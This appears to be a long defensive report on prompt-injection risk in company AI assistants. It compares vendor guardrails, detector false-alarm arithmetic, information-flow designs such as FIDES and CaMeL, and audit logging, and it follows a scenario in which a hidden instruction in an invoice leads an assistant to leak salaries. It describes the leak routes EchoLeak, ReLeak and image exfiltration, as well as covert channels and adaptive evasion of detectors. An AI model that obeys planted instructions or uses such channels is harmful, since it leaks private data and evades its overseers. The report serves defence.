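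Starburst, which sells software for querying a company's databases, relies mostly on instructions to its assistant, AIDA. By default, AIDA is told to treat commands in query results as data and to stay within one set of tables, called a data product. The limit on tables works by changing the model's instructions on each turn, although Starburst describes it as a hard boundary. The tests of models that write queries showed how often such instructions fail. Starburst says guardrails don't replace row-level security, which still applies because AIDA's queries run under the user's identity.

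### Outside email and sensitive data in Copilot

Customers don't have to switch on Copilot's built-in guardrails. According to Microsoft, classifiers check for planted instructions at several stages, and users must start or approve actions such as sending an email. The ReLeak and EchoLeak attacks both got past the classifiers.

In July 2026 Microsoft added a check that runs before a message reaches Copilot. Defender for Office 365, its email security product, now scans emails for planted instructions and quarantines those it classes as attacks with high confidence. According to a Microsoft notice (2026), the check is on by default for customers with Plan 2 or E5 licences. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws over the following weeks, so its test emails may have faced this check too, depending on its licences.

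Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) mentions another new control, a data loss prevention (DLP) option that keeps Copilot from using external email in its answers. The option doesn't need to detect an attack, because it only has to check whether a message came from outside. If the option works as described, it closes the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used.

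The drawback is that Ana can no longer ask Copilot about a quotation that the removal company emailed her. The rule presumably also stops applying once she saves the attachment to a shared folder. Microsoft lets administrators choose which users its default DLP policy for Copilot covers. If the new option allows the same, a company could turn it on for directors, whose assistants can reach the most data, and leave it off for staff who process invoices all day.

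Microsoft's other DLP rules for Copilot address sensitive data, not hostile instructions. Microsoft documents three of them:

- Copilot refuses to answer if the user types a chosen kind of data, such as a passport number.
- Copilot answers such a prompt from internal sources but doesn't send it to a web search.
- Copilot doesn't use the contents of files and emails with a chosen sensitivity label, though it may still cite them.

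The first two rules examine only what the user types, so they don't scan a file that Ana uploads with her question. They also don't help against the invoice, because Ana's typed question contains nothing sensitive and the salaries enter the conversation later, from the table. The label rule, which failed for two mail folders in early 2026, also has gaps by design. It covers emails sent since the start of 2025 and files in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, but not calendar invitations. A change to any rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.

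The first rule comes with a default policy that, according to Microsoft, starts in simulation mode. In this mode it records what the rule would have caught, but blocks nothing until an administrator changes the mode. Starting this way is sensible because it can reveal false alarms before they annoy people, provided that somebody reads the results and then turns the rule on.

The default policy checks for about 90 kinds of data, almost all of them identity, tax and account numbers. Salaries aren't on the list and would be hard to add, since 46,000 could equally be a budget or an inventory count. Companies can define their own types, and Microsoft suggests project names and confidential terms. Pattern matching works well for these because their wording is fixed.

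### What Snowflake's guardrail does with a hostile text

Snowflake introduced its first guardrail, Cortex Guard, in 2024 to filter answers about violence, hate and similar subjects. It used Meta's Llama Guard 2 model, and developers had to turn it on in each call to the language model. In Snowflake's example, the filter used 651 of the 1,240 tokens processed, more than the prompt and the answer together.

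Cortex AI Guardrails, the newer product, checks for planted instructions. Snowflake made it generally available on 20 April 2026 for Cortex Code, its coding agent (Snowflake, *Cortex AI Guardrails (General availability)*, 2026). On 14 May, Snowflake extended it to Cortex Agents and to CoWork, another of the company's assistants, according to a second release note (Snowflake, 2026).

The protection has two layers. The lower layer is always on and compares the meaning of text with known injection techniques, so it can recognise a familiar attack in new words. The upper layer is optional. It uses a language model, which Snowflake trained further on injection attacks, to check each tool's results for signs of an attack, including unfamiliar types. Checking tool results is the right approach for Ana's invoice, because an agent receives the invoice as the result of a search tool.

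Snowflake's descriptions conflict on what happens after the guardrail detects malicious input. In the launch post, Snowflake (2026) says the guardrail notifies the main model of malicious intent, then says in the next sentence that malicious inputs are blocked. The product documentation, *Cortex AI Guardrails*, says the guardrail scans tool results to "detect and flag" injections. It mentions blocking in a general claim about layered protection, but doesn't say that flagged results are kept from the main model.

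The timing is unclear too. The launch post places the guardrail between the tool and the main model, which suggests that the guardrail checks each result before the model reads it. But the post also says the check runs in parallel with the agent and adds no delay. If the agent doesn't wait, it may read the invoice before the check finishes.

The documentation therefore supports the claim that hostile text is flagged, but not that it is blocked, and a customer should assume that the main model may receive the text along with a warning. A warning is much weaker than blocking because the outcome still depends on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A specific warning about one passage could still work well, especially with a current model. But Dahal and Xiong found that a general instruction to be cautious made one small model endorse more false claims, so the effect of a warning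 needs to be measured.

An administrator turns on the upper layer with one setting for the whole account, so each team doesn't have to remember to do it. The account must allow Snowflake to process data in more than one region, which some companies forbid for legal reasons, and government accounts can't use the feature. Snowflake charges by the amount of text scanned. The list of supported products doesn't include model calls inside ordinary SQL queries. A company that uses such a call to sort customer complaints can't count on this guardrail to check them, even though customers wrote the text.

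### The products side by side

The table covers the guardrails as their vendors describe them. "Off" means that the customer has to set up or enable the check.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Method | Default | Limits the vendor states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot classifiers | Planted instructions, at several stages | Classifiers | On | None specific |
| Defender for Office 365 | Incoming email | Detection, then quarantine | On with some licences | Quarantine is automatic only at high confidence |
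| Prompt Shields | Prompts, documents, tool responses | Classifiers | Prompts only, on Azure | Trained and tested in eight languages |
| Purview DLP rules for Copilot | Typed prompts, labelled files and emails | Patterns and labels | Prompt policy logs only | No scan of uploaded files |
| Snowflake's baseline | Known injection techniques | Comparison by meaning | On | None specific |
| Cortex AI Guardrails | Tool results | Specially trained model | Off | Some false alarms; needs cross-region processing |
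| Model Armor | Prompts, answers, documents | Filters with confidence levels | Off | Judges each message alone; doesn't decode encoded text |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Text that the developer submits or tags | Filters with adjustable strength | Off | No prompt-attack check without tags on two interfaces |
| Databricks service policies | Prompts, answers, tool results | Model judges and patterns | Off (beta) | Don't run on some older request types; verdicts can vary |
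| Starburst guardrails | Message length; otherwise none separately | Instructions to the main model | On, except topic filter | No independent check of outside tools' results |

A company that uses several of these products can't assume that they all run the same checks on a document. Defender might check the removal company's invoice when it arrives by email, but the same invoice might go unchecked when someone uploads it to a database.

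### What do accuracy figures mean when attacks are rare?

The vendors' guides to these products don't include detection or false-alarm rates. Snowflake calls its guardrail "optimized for high accuracy" and warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate prompts. Google Cloud describes the false-alarm risk at its three settings as very low, moderate and high. For spotlighting, Microsoft refers readers to a research paper. It also hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, and customers can download a third-party assessment. Such a test can find faults for Microsoft to fix, but it doesn't show what share of future attacks the classifiers will stop.

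Even excellent figures could mislead a buyer. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of hostile texts and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. The assistant at Ana's company answers 100,000 questions and reads ten passages for each, which makes a million texts, and ten of them are hostile. The expected results are

attacks caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person spent one minute checking each alarm, the false ones would take 167 hours. If the system blocked every flagged passage, nearly 10% of questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would lose at least one of their ten passages, and employees would complain about that long before anyone noticed an attack.

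For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless text in 100,000, a rate a thousand times lower than 1%. This probably explains some of Google's advice. In its Model Armor guide, Google suggests that the most sensitive setting might suit prompt injection, because missing an attack is so serious. But for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its own assistant for companies, it recommends the least sensitive setting to avoid false alarms.

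The calculation slightly overstates the workload. Assistants retrieve the same documents repeatedly, so one relocation policy might cause 500 of the false alarms, and a reviewer could clear them all at once. A company can also check less text. Microsoft suggests considering an exemption for trusted sources. If 90% of the million texts came from folders that only HR can edit, exempting them would cut the false alarms to about 1,000. The exemption is safe only while outsiders' text stays out of those folders.

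### What happens when the attacker tries again?

The second sum concerns misses. If a detector lets through 1% of hostile texts, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost, but repeating the *same* email may not help, since the detector could classify it the same way each time. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by studying which versions fail and changing the next one. Researchers call this an *adaptive* attack. In a fixed test, by contrast, they run a list of prepared attacks once and count the failures.

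Fixed tests can overstate how well a detector works, especially one trained on published attacks. Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on known techniques and keeps updating it, and Snowflake's baseline also compares text with known techniques. A test that uses those same techniques mostly measures whether the detector recognizes attacks it already covers. Hosted injection detectors are known to miss some adaptive attacks, so a high score on a fixed list is weak evidence that a detector will stop a determined attacker.

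Liu and colleagues' quotation filter worked well against single questions, but let through nearly half of the hidden facts when attackers could adapt their questions to earlier replies. The test didn't include the guardrails in the table, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how well these products work.

Microsoft tested injection defences in its LLMail-Inject contest, where more than 800 participants submitted over 370,000 prompts. The contest was a more realistic test than a fixed list of prompts because participants could revise their attempts. Microsoft released all the prompts for other researchers to use.

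Microsoft's summary of the contest gives its size but no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the defences held. Participants submitted an average of about 460 prompts each. If a detector missed 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 460 times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. A defence has to catch well over 99% of attempts to withstand that much effort from one person, let alone from an AI agent like the ones Cato used to find the ReLeak flaws.

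An outsider attacking Ana's company learns less from failed attempts than a contestant does, because a failed email usually gets no reply. But many of these guardrails are commercial services, so an attacker can buy access to the same product and practise on it. Custom rules and custom training help a little because the attacker's copy won't have them.

### Do the layers make up for it?

Vendors don't generally claim that guardrails stop everything. Microsoft distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It considers reliable detection of planted instructions an open problem, and says it designs its systems so that any that get through don't harm customers. Snowflake and AWS also present their guardrails as one layer among several.

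The reply is reasonable, but its value depends on the other layers. Suppose the company adds a second detector like the first. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a hostile text only 0.01% of the time. But the second detector was probably trained on many of the same published attacks, so a text that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. If they always missed the same texts, the second would catch nothing new. If either detector could raise the alarm and their false alarms were independent, a million texts would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

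The company could instead act only when both detectors flag a document. If the detectors made mistakes independently, they would still catch 9.8 of the ten attacks and raise only about 100 false alarms. But some harmless documents, such as an IT manual full of commands, look suspicious to any detector, so the real number of false alarms would be higher.

Layers that don't depend on recognising hostile text are more valuable. A simple way to judge them is to assume that the detector has failed and see what remains. If Ana's assistant had protections like Copilot's, and the hidden instruction in the invoice got through, they would help to different degrees:

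- Permissions would limit the loss to the northern salaries and Ana's 200 documents.
- The label rule would keep out documents with a protected label, as long as the label was present and the rule worked.
- The rules for typed prompts would do nothing, because Ana typed a harmless question.
- A pattern filter on the answer would probably miss the salaries, which look like any other numbers.
- The approval step would stop an email to the attacker if Ana read it before she clicked "send".

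Approval doesn't prevent leaks through images, because the browser loads images automatically, so protection depends on whether the vendor has closed the outbound channel. In July 2025 Microsoft described how it had deterministically blocked one such leak, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger, and had looked for variants of it. SearchLeak and ReLeak later got data out through images by other routes. A deterministic block can guarantee only that the specific route it covers stays closed.

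## Can a system be built so that a misled model cannot leak data?

No detector catches every planted instruction, so a designer can assume that the model will sometimes obey one and limit the harm that can follow. Microsoft advises developers to assume this. OpenAI takes a similar view in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which quotes an attack email that reads much like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

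OpenAI compares the solution to how companies manage customer service. An employer expects some customers to fool the staff, so it caps the refunds staff can give. The equivalent for Ana's assistant is to remove one of the three conditions for theft. The outbound channel is usually the easiest to remove, because the assistant is useless without private data and outside text is hard to keep out of a company's files.

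### Closing the obvious channels

Ana's company could take five measures without changing the model:

| Measure | What Ana loses |
|---|---|
| Load no images from outside addresses | Photos, logos and charts from the web |
| Open links only to approved addresses | Some useful pages, and time spent on warnings |
| Allow no web search in a session that holds company data | Current information, such as market pay |
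| Give generated code no network access | Code that fetches exchange rates or software libraries |
| Keep outside mail and internal files in separate sessions | Questions that need both |

OpenAI combines several of these in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts started getting it in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT in this mode reads only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date, and may not show images in ordinary answers. It can't download files, and users can't give code from its Canvas editor network access. Agent mode and Deep Research, which carries out long investigations, don't work.

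Lockdown Mode leaves open some routes for leaking data. In a company workspace it doesn't turn off every connected app, so an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting the assistant write to any app where an outsider might see the result. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own list of permitted sites.

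A list of approved sites offers only limited protection. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at an approved address and end at an attacker's. The Copilot flaws involved a similar weakness, in which trusted Microsoft services contacted outside servers. A short list also produces many false alarms, and people learn to click through the warnings.

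OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public pages, built by software that never sees users' conversations. A newly composed address carrying Ana's salary won't be in that index, so ChatGPT tries another page or shows a warning. The check should also catch some harmless addresses, such as a new page or a private link to a shared document. Embrace The Red, an independent security blog, judges in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the problem isn't solved but attacks have become more complex.

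Chat apps can create a channel for leaking data that the assistant's designers overlook. Willison (2024) points out that Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a preview. If the assistant posts a link, the chat app sends a request to it before anyone clicks. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages, though this is slightly less convenient.

Microsoft's *Manage web searches in Copilot separately from optional connected experiences* describes a policy that turns web search off in Copilot's Work mode and leaves it on in Web mode. Administrators can apply the policy to particular groups, so the pay team could have a stricter rule than the marketing team.

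Separate sessions for mail and files are more awkward. Suppose Ana wants to compare the removal company's invoice with the relocation budget. She could read the total in a session that sees only her mail, then type "3,800" into a session that sees only internal files. The number can't carry an instruction, but pasting in the whole invoice would bring the planted text with it and defeat the separation. A memory feature that carries facts between chats could also transfer the planted text without her noticing, and Lockdown Mode leaves memory on. The mail session needs its own limits because Ana's mail is also private.

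### Labels that travel with the data

Ana's typed number is a manual version of *information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents by giving every piece of data two labels. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an attacker could have written it.

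When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The result is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.

Suppose that Ana asks her assistant to deal with a query from the removal company, and the company's email contains a hidden instruction to send it the salary table. The assistant's labels change as it reads:

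| What the assistant reads | Who may read that item | Is it trusted? | The assistant's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes | Anyone; trusted |
| The email | Ana, the removal company | No | Ana, the removal company; untrusted |
| The salary table | Ana, the pay director | Yes | Ana only; untrusted |

The assistant now tries to send the salaries to the removal company. Before the message leaves, ordinary software checks two rules:

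- **Trusted action.** The decision to send must not depend on untrusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** Every recipient must be allowed to read everything that went into the message.

The message breaks both rules, so the software stops it. The check doesn't depend on the email's wording, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing the instruction.

A designer can require a request to meet both rules or at least one. Requiring only one lets Ana share data deliberately. If she asks the assistant to send the northern salaries to an outside auditor, and the assistant has read no untrusted text, the software can treat the request as hers and allow it.

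The same labels can stop a harmless message. If the assistant tries to send the salaries to the pay director, who is allowed to see them, the message breaks both rules because the assistant has read an untrusted email and the director wasn't one of that email's recipients. The software can't tell which text influenced the model, so it assumes that all of it did. Researchers call the build-up of unnecessary labels *label creep*. Both of the best-known designs try to avoid it by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

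### FIDES and CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, separates a *planner* from the data. The planner is the model that chooses which tools to use. If Ana asks it to email the invoice total to the relocation manager, it works like this:

1. The planner requests the invoice. The system stores the text under a name and shows the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks a second, *quarantined* model to find the total. This model can read the invoice but has no tools. The system stores its answer under another name.
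3. The planner writes a message to the relocation manager that refers to the stored answer. The system checks the labels, inserts the number and sends the message.

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't query salaries or send anything. It can still return a wrong total.

In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what a document contains. If Ana wants a meeting booked whenever someone emails her to request one, the quarantined model can return just "yes" or "no", which is too short to contain an instruction. The planner can also open the full text, but the system then treats the session as untrusted and blocks later actions that require a trusted one.

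Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, sets more of the plan in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one model turns the user's request into a Python program and leaves the untrusted data to a quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks the company's policy before every tool call. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the main difference is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, while FIDES can open a document and accept the restrictions that follow.

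Both designs assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are right. Under those conditions, FIDES guarantees that secret data won't flow directly to somewhere an outsider can see, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives a mild example from a related system, TACIT. An attacker planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but it quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation.

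*AgentDojo* (2024) provides the standard test. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, then plants instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Measure | Undefended agent | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all areas | 152 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed without an attack | 75.0% | 59.0% |
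| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly, including three for FIDES. The policy checks were essential, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without them.

Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids when an outsider could have written the file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

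Estimates of how much task performance CaMeL loses vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. The rerun connected CaMeL's published code to the test through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL, at up to 30%.

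### Rules for agents that use databases

A database can enforce flow rules too. An ordinary permission determines which rows Ana may read, but not how she may combine them. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a physician may read both customer profiles and health records, but may link them only where a consent record exists. The paper's system rewrites each query so that the database checks such rules while it computes the answer. In tests on five database engines, this added almost no time.

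Ana's company could require every average salary to include at least three people. It could also keep rows written by customers out of any query result that goes into a prompt, which would have prevented the model from seeing the planted text in Trend Micro's customer record. But the system checks one query at a time, so it can't stop Ana from working out Tom's salary from two permitted averages. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) also points out that the database's record of where data came from is no longer enough once the data leaves for a file, a prompt or another program.

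In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) extend the method to an agent's other tools. Their system records everything that enters or leaves a tool as rows in a table, and checks where each value came from before the agent acts. For example, a shopping agent may buy a product from the user's order history but not one named in an advertisement. A similar rule for Ana's assistant could require every recipient's address to come from the staff directory.

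On AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo, the system completed 61% of tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and no attack succeeded. Each of nine other defences, including CaMeL, either completed far fewer tasks or let many attacks through. Much of the benefit came from telling the agent what it had done wrong. Ending the task at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%, and giving a general warning cut it by 10.5%. Giving a specific explanation that included the permitted sources raised it by 6.5% compared with no defence.

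The 0% is less of a guarantee than FIDES's. AgentDyn often puts the planted instruction in the same document as information that the agent needs, so the system can't separate them by the document's origin. In these cases it uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions, so the system is partly a detector. The researchers also tested it against only one kind of prepared attack. A model wrote most of the rules, task by task, and some were strict enough to block safe actions.

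For document search, *SD-RAG* (2026) proposes controlling which parts of the retrieved passages a model can reveal in its answer. This would suit the exit interviews, where Ana needs the themes but not the names.

### Is the lost usefulness a fair comparison?

Tests like AgentDojo usually let the undefended agent act without asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues object that many real agents must ask before they do anything consequential, because their owners don't trust them. A defended agent should therefore get credit for each approval request it no longer needs to make.

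The PRUDENTIA paper counts the approvals that several agents needed on AgentDojo when running OpenAI's o3-mini. PRUDENTIA, the paper's own design, builds on FIDES and has a planner that is given the rules and is designed to avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
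| Asks only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

This is a good reply for agents that send messages or move money. It helps less with an assistant that only searches and summarises, because nobody would have asked Ana to approve those steps.

Other designers try to remove labels that don't apply. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In tests on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of seven alternatives, and no attack call got past the trust rule. But it also dropped the labels of a small share of the attack inputs. Because such estimates can be wrong, a system that relies on them loses some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

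*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an older remedy, controlled exceptions. *Declassification* releases a particular secret, and *endorsement* lets the system treat a particular untrusted item as trusted for a stated purpose. The user usually has to decide when to make an exception.

### Approval requests that people wave through

Human approval is the last barrier in many products, but it works only if people read what they approve. If Ana has already approved thirty harmless messages that day, she may approve the next one without reading it.

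Fewer approval requests should help, and endorsement can reduce them sharply. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user reads and endorses an email containing ten jobs for the agent, which can then do them all after one request instead of ten. But a careless click then has wider consequences. If Ana endorses an invoice without noticing its hidden instruction, the system treats that instruction as trusted. Approving each action separately would give her another chance to notice the salaries.

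The tests don't show which arrangement is safer with real people, because Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that a person would stop every malicious action. Nobody measured how often tired employees stop such actions.

The content of the approval screen also matters, because a misled model could write a summary that describes the message as a routine reply. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't change. Ana's screen should show the exact recipient, the full message and a plain warning that the message contains salary data and the assistant has read outside text. OpenAI's link check applies the same idea when it shows users the information that would be sent out.

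### Old data has no labels

Ana's company has years of documents that nobody labelled for trust. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by marking every type of field that an AgentDojo attack used as untrusted. No company has a list of the fields that attackers will use in its own data, so the test's result of zero successful attacks shows what the rules can do with nearly ideal labels.

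Software can infer some labels. FIDES takes an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes inferring permitted readers from existing access control lists. Reusing these lists saves a lot of work, but it copies any oversharing into the labels. If a salary file is mistakenly open to the whole company, the permitted-flow rule will let the assistant send it to any employee.

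Trust is harder to infer, because an access control list doesn't show who wrote the text. The company could start by treating everything as untrusted except folders that only certain staff can edit, then add exceptions as people complain. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after an injection detector clears it. That would make old files more useful, but any attack the detector missed would then count as trusted. They warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee.

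### Channels that nobody listed

An attacker may be able to learn something from what an agent does, even if its messages contain no secrets. Microsoft calls this a *covert channel*. If an outsider can see whether the agent made a certain request, each decision to make it or not can reveal one bit. A salary below 65,536 takes

log₂ 65,536 = 16

such decisions. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through the order or timing of an agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap and argues that an attacker can make such leaks efficient. Costa and colleagues had accepted it knowingly in 2025, because closing it completely would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Hiding untrusted text from the planner also makes it harder for an attacker to control those decisions.

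Data can also leak in a more ordinary way, through the model's reply. FIDES normally checks labels just before a tool call and treats replies to the user as harmless, but EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image in a reply. Costa and colleagues say that designers can check replies too where necessary. Company search needs this check unless the application blocks all outside images.

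Labels are also reliable only if each tool is described accurately. Someone who labelled Copilot's code sandbox from Microsoft's documentation would have recorded it as having no network access, and ReLeak showed that this was wrong. The designers' best answer is to turn off whatever they can't vouch for. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, though it still warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Ana's company can apply this rule more strictly than a general product can, because an assistant for pay questions only needs to read a few tables and show plain text. The company can leave out web search, code and email.

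## What can a customer log, test and demand?

If Ana's company uses an assistant that runs in a vendor's cloud, it can't inspect the servers or repair the code, so it depends on the vendor to find and fix flaws there. The company can still change its own settings, turn off features it doesn't trust, read the vendor's logs and test the assistant from outside.

### Who is responsible for what?

Cloud vendors call this division of work the *shared responsibility model*. For finished software that customers rent, such as Microsoft 365, the vendor manages "everything except data, devices, accounts, and identities", according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. Snowflake tells customers who use its AI features that "you are responsible for managing access to your Customer Data".

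A company that builds more of its own AI system has more to secure. Microsoft divides an AI product into the platform that runs the model, the application that gathers data and assembles the prompt, and the way people use it. With Copilot, Microsoft runs the platform and the application. If Ana's company built its own assistant on Azure, it would also have to secure the application, including the permission filter on its search. Microsoft recommends starting with a ready-made assistant because this leaves the customer with the least to secure, but it also sells one and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

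The customer of a ready-made assistant is responsible mainly for access lists, sensitivity labels, optional guardrails and staff training. Microsoft gives customers "full responsibility" for training.

This makes it easy to assign responsibility for some failures. An overshared folder is the customer's problem, and a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is mainly the vendor's. Responsibility for the confidential-email fault is harder to assign, because customers had set the rule correctly and Microsoft's code didn't apply it in two mail folders. Microsoft had to fix the code, but customers who relied on the rule still had to check whether it worked.

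### Fixes that customers never hear about

Cloud vendors used to publish flaws only when customers had to act on them. Microsoft (2024) began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Its entry for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says there is "no action for users of this service to take".

The policy doesn't promise the same for less severe flaws. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below critical, and fixed it in August. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Microsoft issued no CVE number and told Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

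Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. Nobody has published figures on how often records went missing, but Korman found the gap by accident while testing another product, so it may not have been rare. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) agrees that the gap undermined the log's credibility. A company that had used the log to decide whether a departing employee took files would have had good reason to review that decision.

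### What an investigator needs

Suppose the northern salaries turn up at the removal company. Ana may have sent them, or her assistant may have done so after reading a planted instruction. If the log shows only a harmless question followed by a salary query, an investigator can't tell which happened. The log would also need to include the invoice that the assistant retrieved.

The table compares what the vendors document for Copilot in Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for governing data, and for Snowflake's own agents.

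| What the investigator needs | Microsoft Purview | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, with time and application | Yes |
| Agent | Name, identifier and version | Type, name and version |
| Question and answer | Message identifiers; the text is stored elsewhere | Full text, for people with a special privilege |
| Sources retrieved | Files and messages, with their labels | Inputs and outputs of each search |
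| Query run | No common field for SQL | Yes |
| Rows returned | No common field | Should appear in the output of the query step |
| Blocked content | Policy that blocked a source; flags for detected attacks | Not among the listed contents |

**Purview.** Microsoft logs Copilot use automatically if a company has auditing enabled. To read a conversation, however, an investigator has to search the user's mailbox, where a hidden folder holds the prompts and responses, or use activity explorer, a Microsoft screen that can display the text. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, Microsoft, 2026) warns that a keyword search may return only part of an exchange. An optional setting adds the Copilot messages from 12 hours before and after each match.

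The log's list of accessed files can omit the document a user is working in. In an example from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, a user works with Copilot inside a Word document. The list is empty, and the document appears in a separate field for what the user had open. An investigator should search both fields.

Purview can also flag a source in which Microsoft detected a planted instruction. These flags help customers find failed attacks, but a missing flag is weak evidence that a source is safe. In the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's protections missed the hostile emails, so the log presumably wouldn't have flagged them either.

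Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. A customer who learned of the ReLeak flaws when Cato published them on 3 December 2026 could therefore search back only to 6 June. Any records of earlier use of the flaws would be gone unless the customer had exported them or arranged to keep them longer.

Snowflake's agent logs are more detailed. *Monitor Cortex Agent requests* describes a trace for each question, which records the agent's planning, every tool call, the SQL and the final response. Nobody can modify the entries. If Ana's assistant ran on Snowflake, an investigator could follow her question from the invoice to the salary query.

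These logs have gaps too. Snowflake redacts some details for agents that come with another company's app. A company that uses Snowflake's search service directly gets request logs only if it turns them on. Full traces are also a second copy of the data. If a query returned salaries, the trace may contain them, so Snowflake requires an account administrator to grant the right to read the unredacted text. Ana's company should give that right to very few people.

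### Telling Ana from her agent

Identity propagation can make a log harder to interpret. If every query carries Ana's identity, the log records that Ana read the salaries even when an agent chose to read them.

Snowflake deals with this by marking sessions in which an agent is active. A column in its query history shows the type of agent behind each query, and its access history lists the whole chain when one agent calls another. Snowflake began adding that column to customers' accounts on 27 July 2026, according to its *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views* (2026), so the column won't help with many older incidents.

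Snowflake's own agents get the mark automatically, but outside agents get it only if the company connects them in a supported way. If a developer gives an agent one of Ana's ordinary access tokens and does nothing else, the column stays empty and the agent's queries look like hers.

The same mistake can weaken the access controls. A company can write a rule that hides tax numbers whenever an agent is active, or set an account-wide ceiling on what agents may do. Both work only if Snowflake recognises the agent. An unmarked agent would get all the access Ana's role allows, unless the company had attached a limit directly to the agent's access token. Before trusting either control, the company should run one query through every connected agent and check that the mark appears.

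### Checking that the log works

Documentation can be wrong about what a product logs, as it was about Copilot's sandbox. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested Microsoft's tool for building agents and found that, in August and September 2025, it did not log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation said it would. These included changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and to its conversation logging. Someone with editing rights could have exposed an agent to strangers and stopped it from recording what they asked, without leaving a record of either change.

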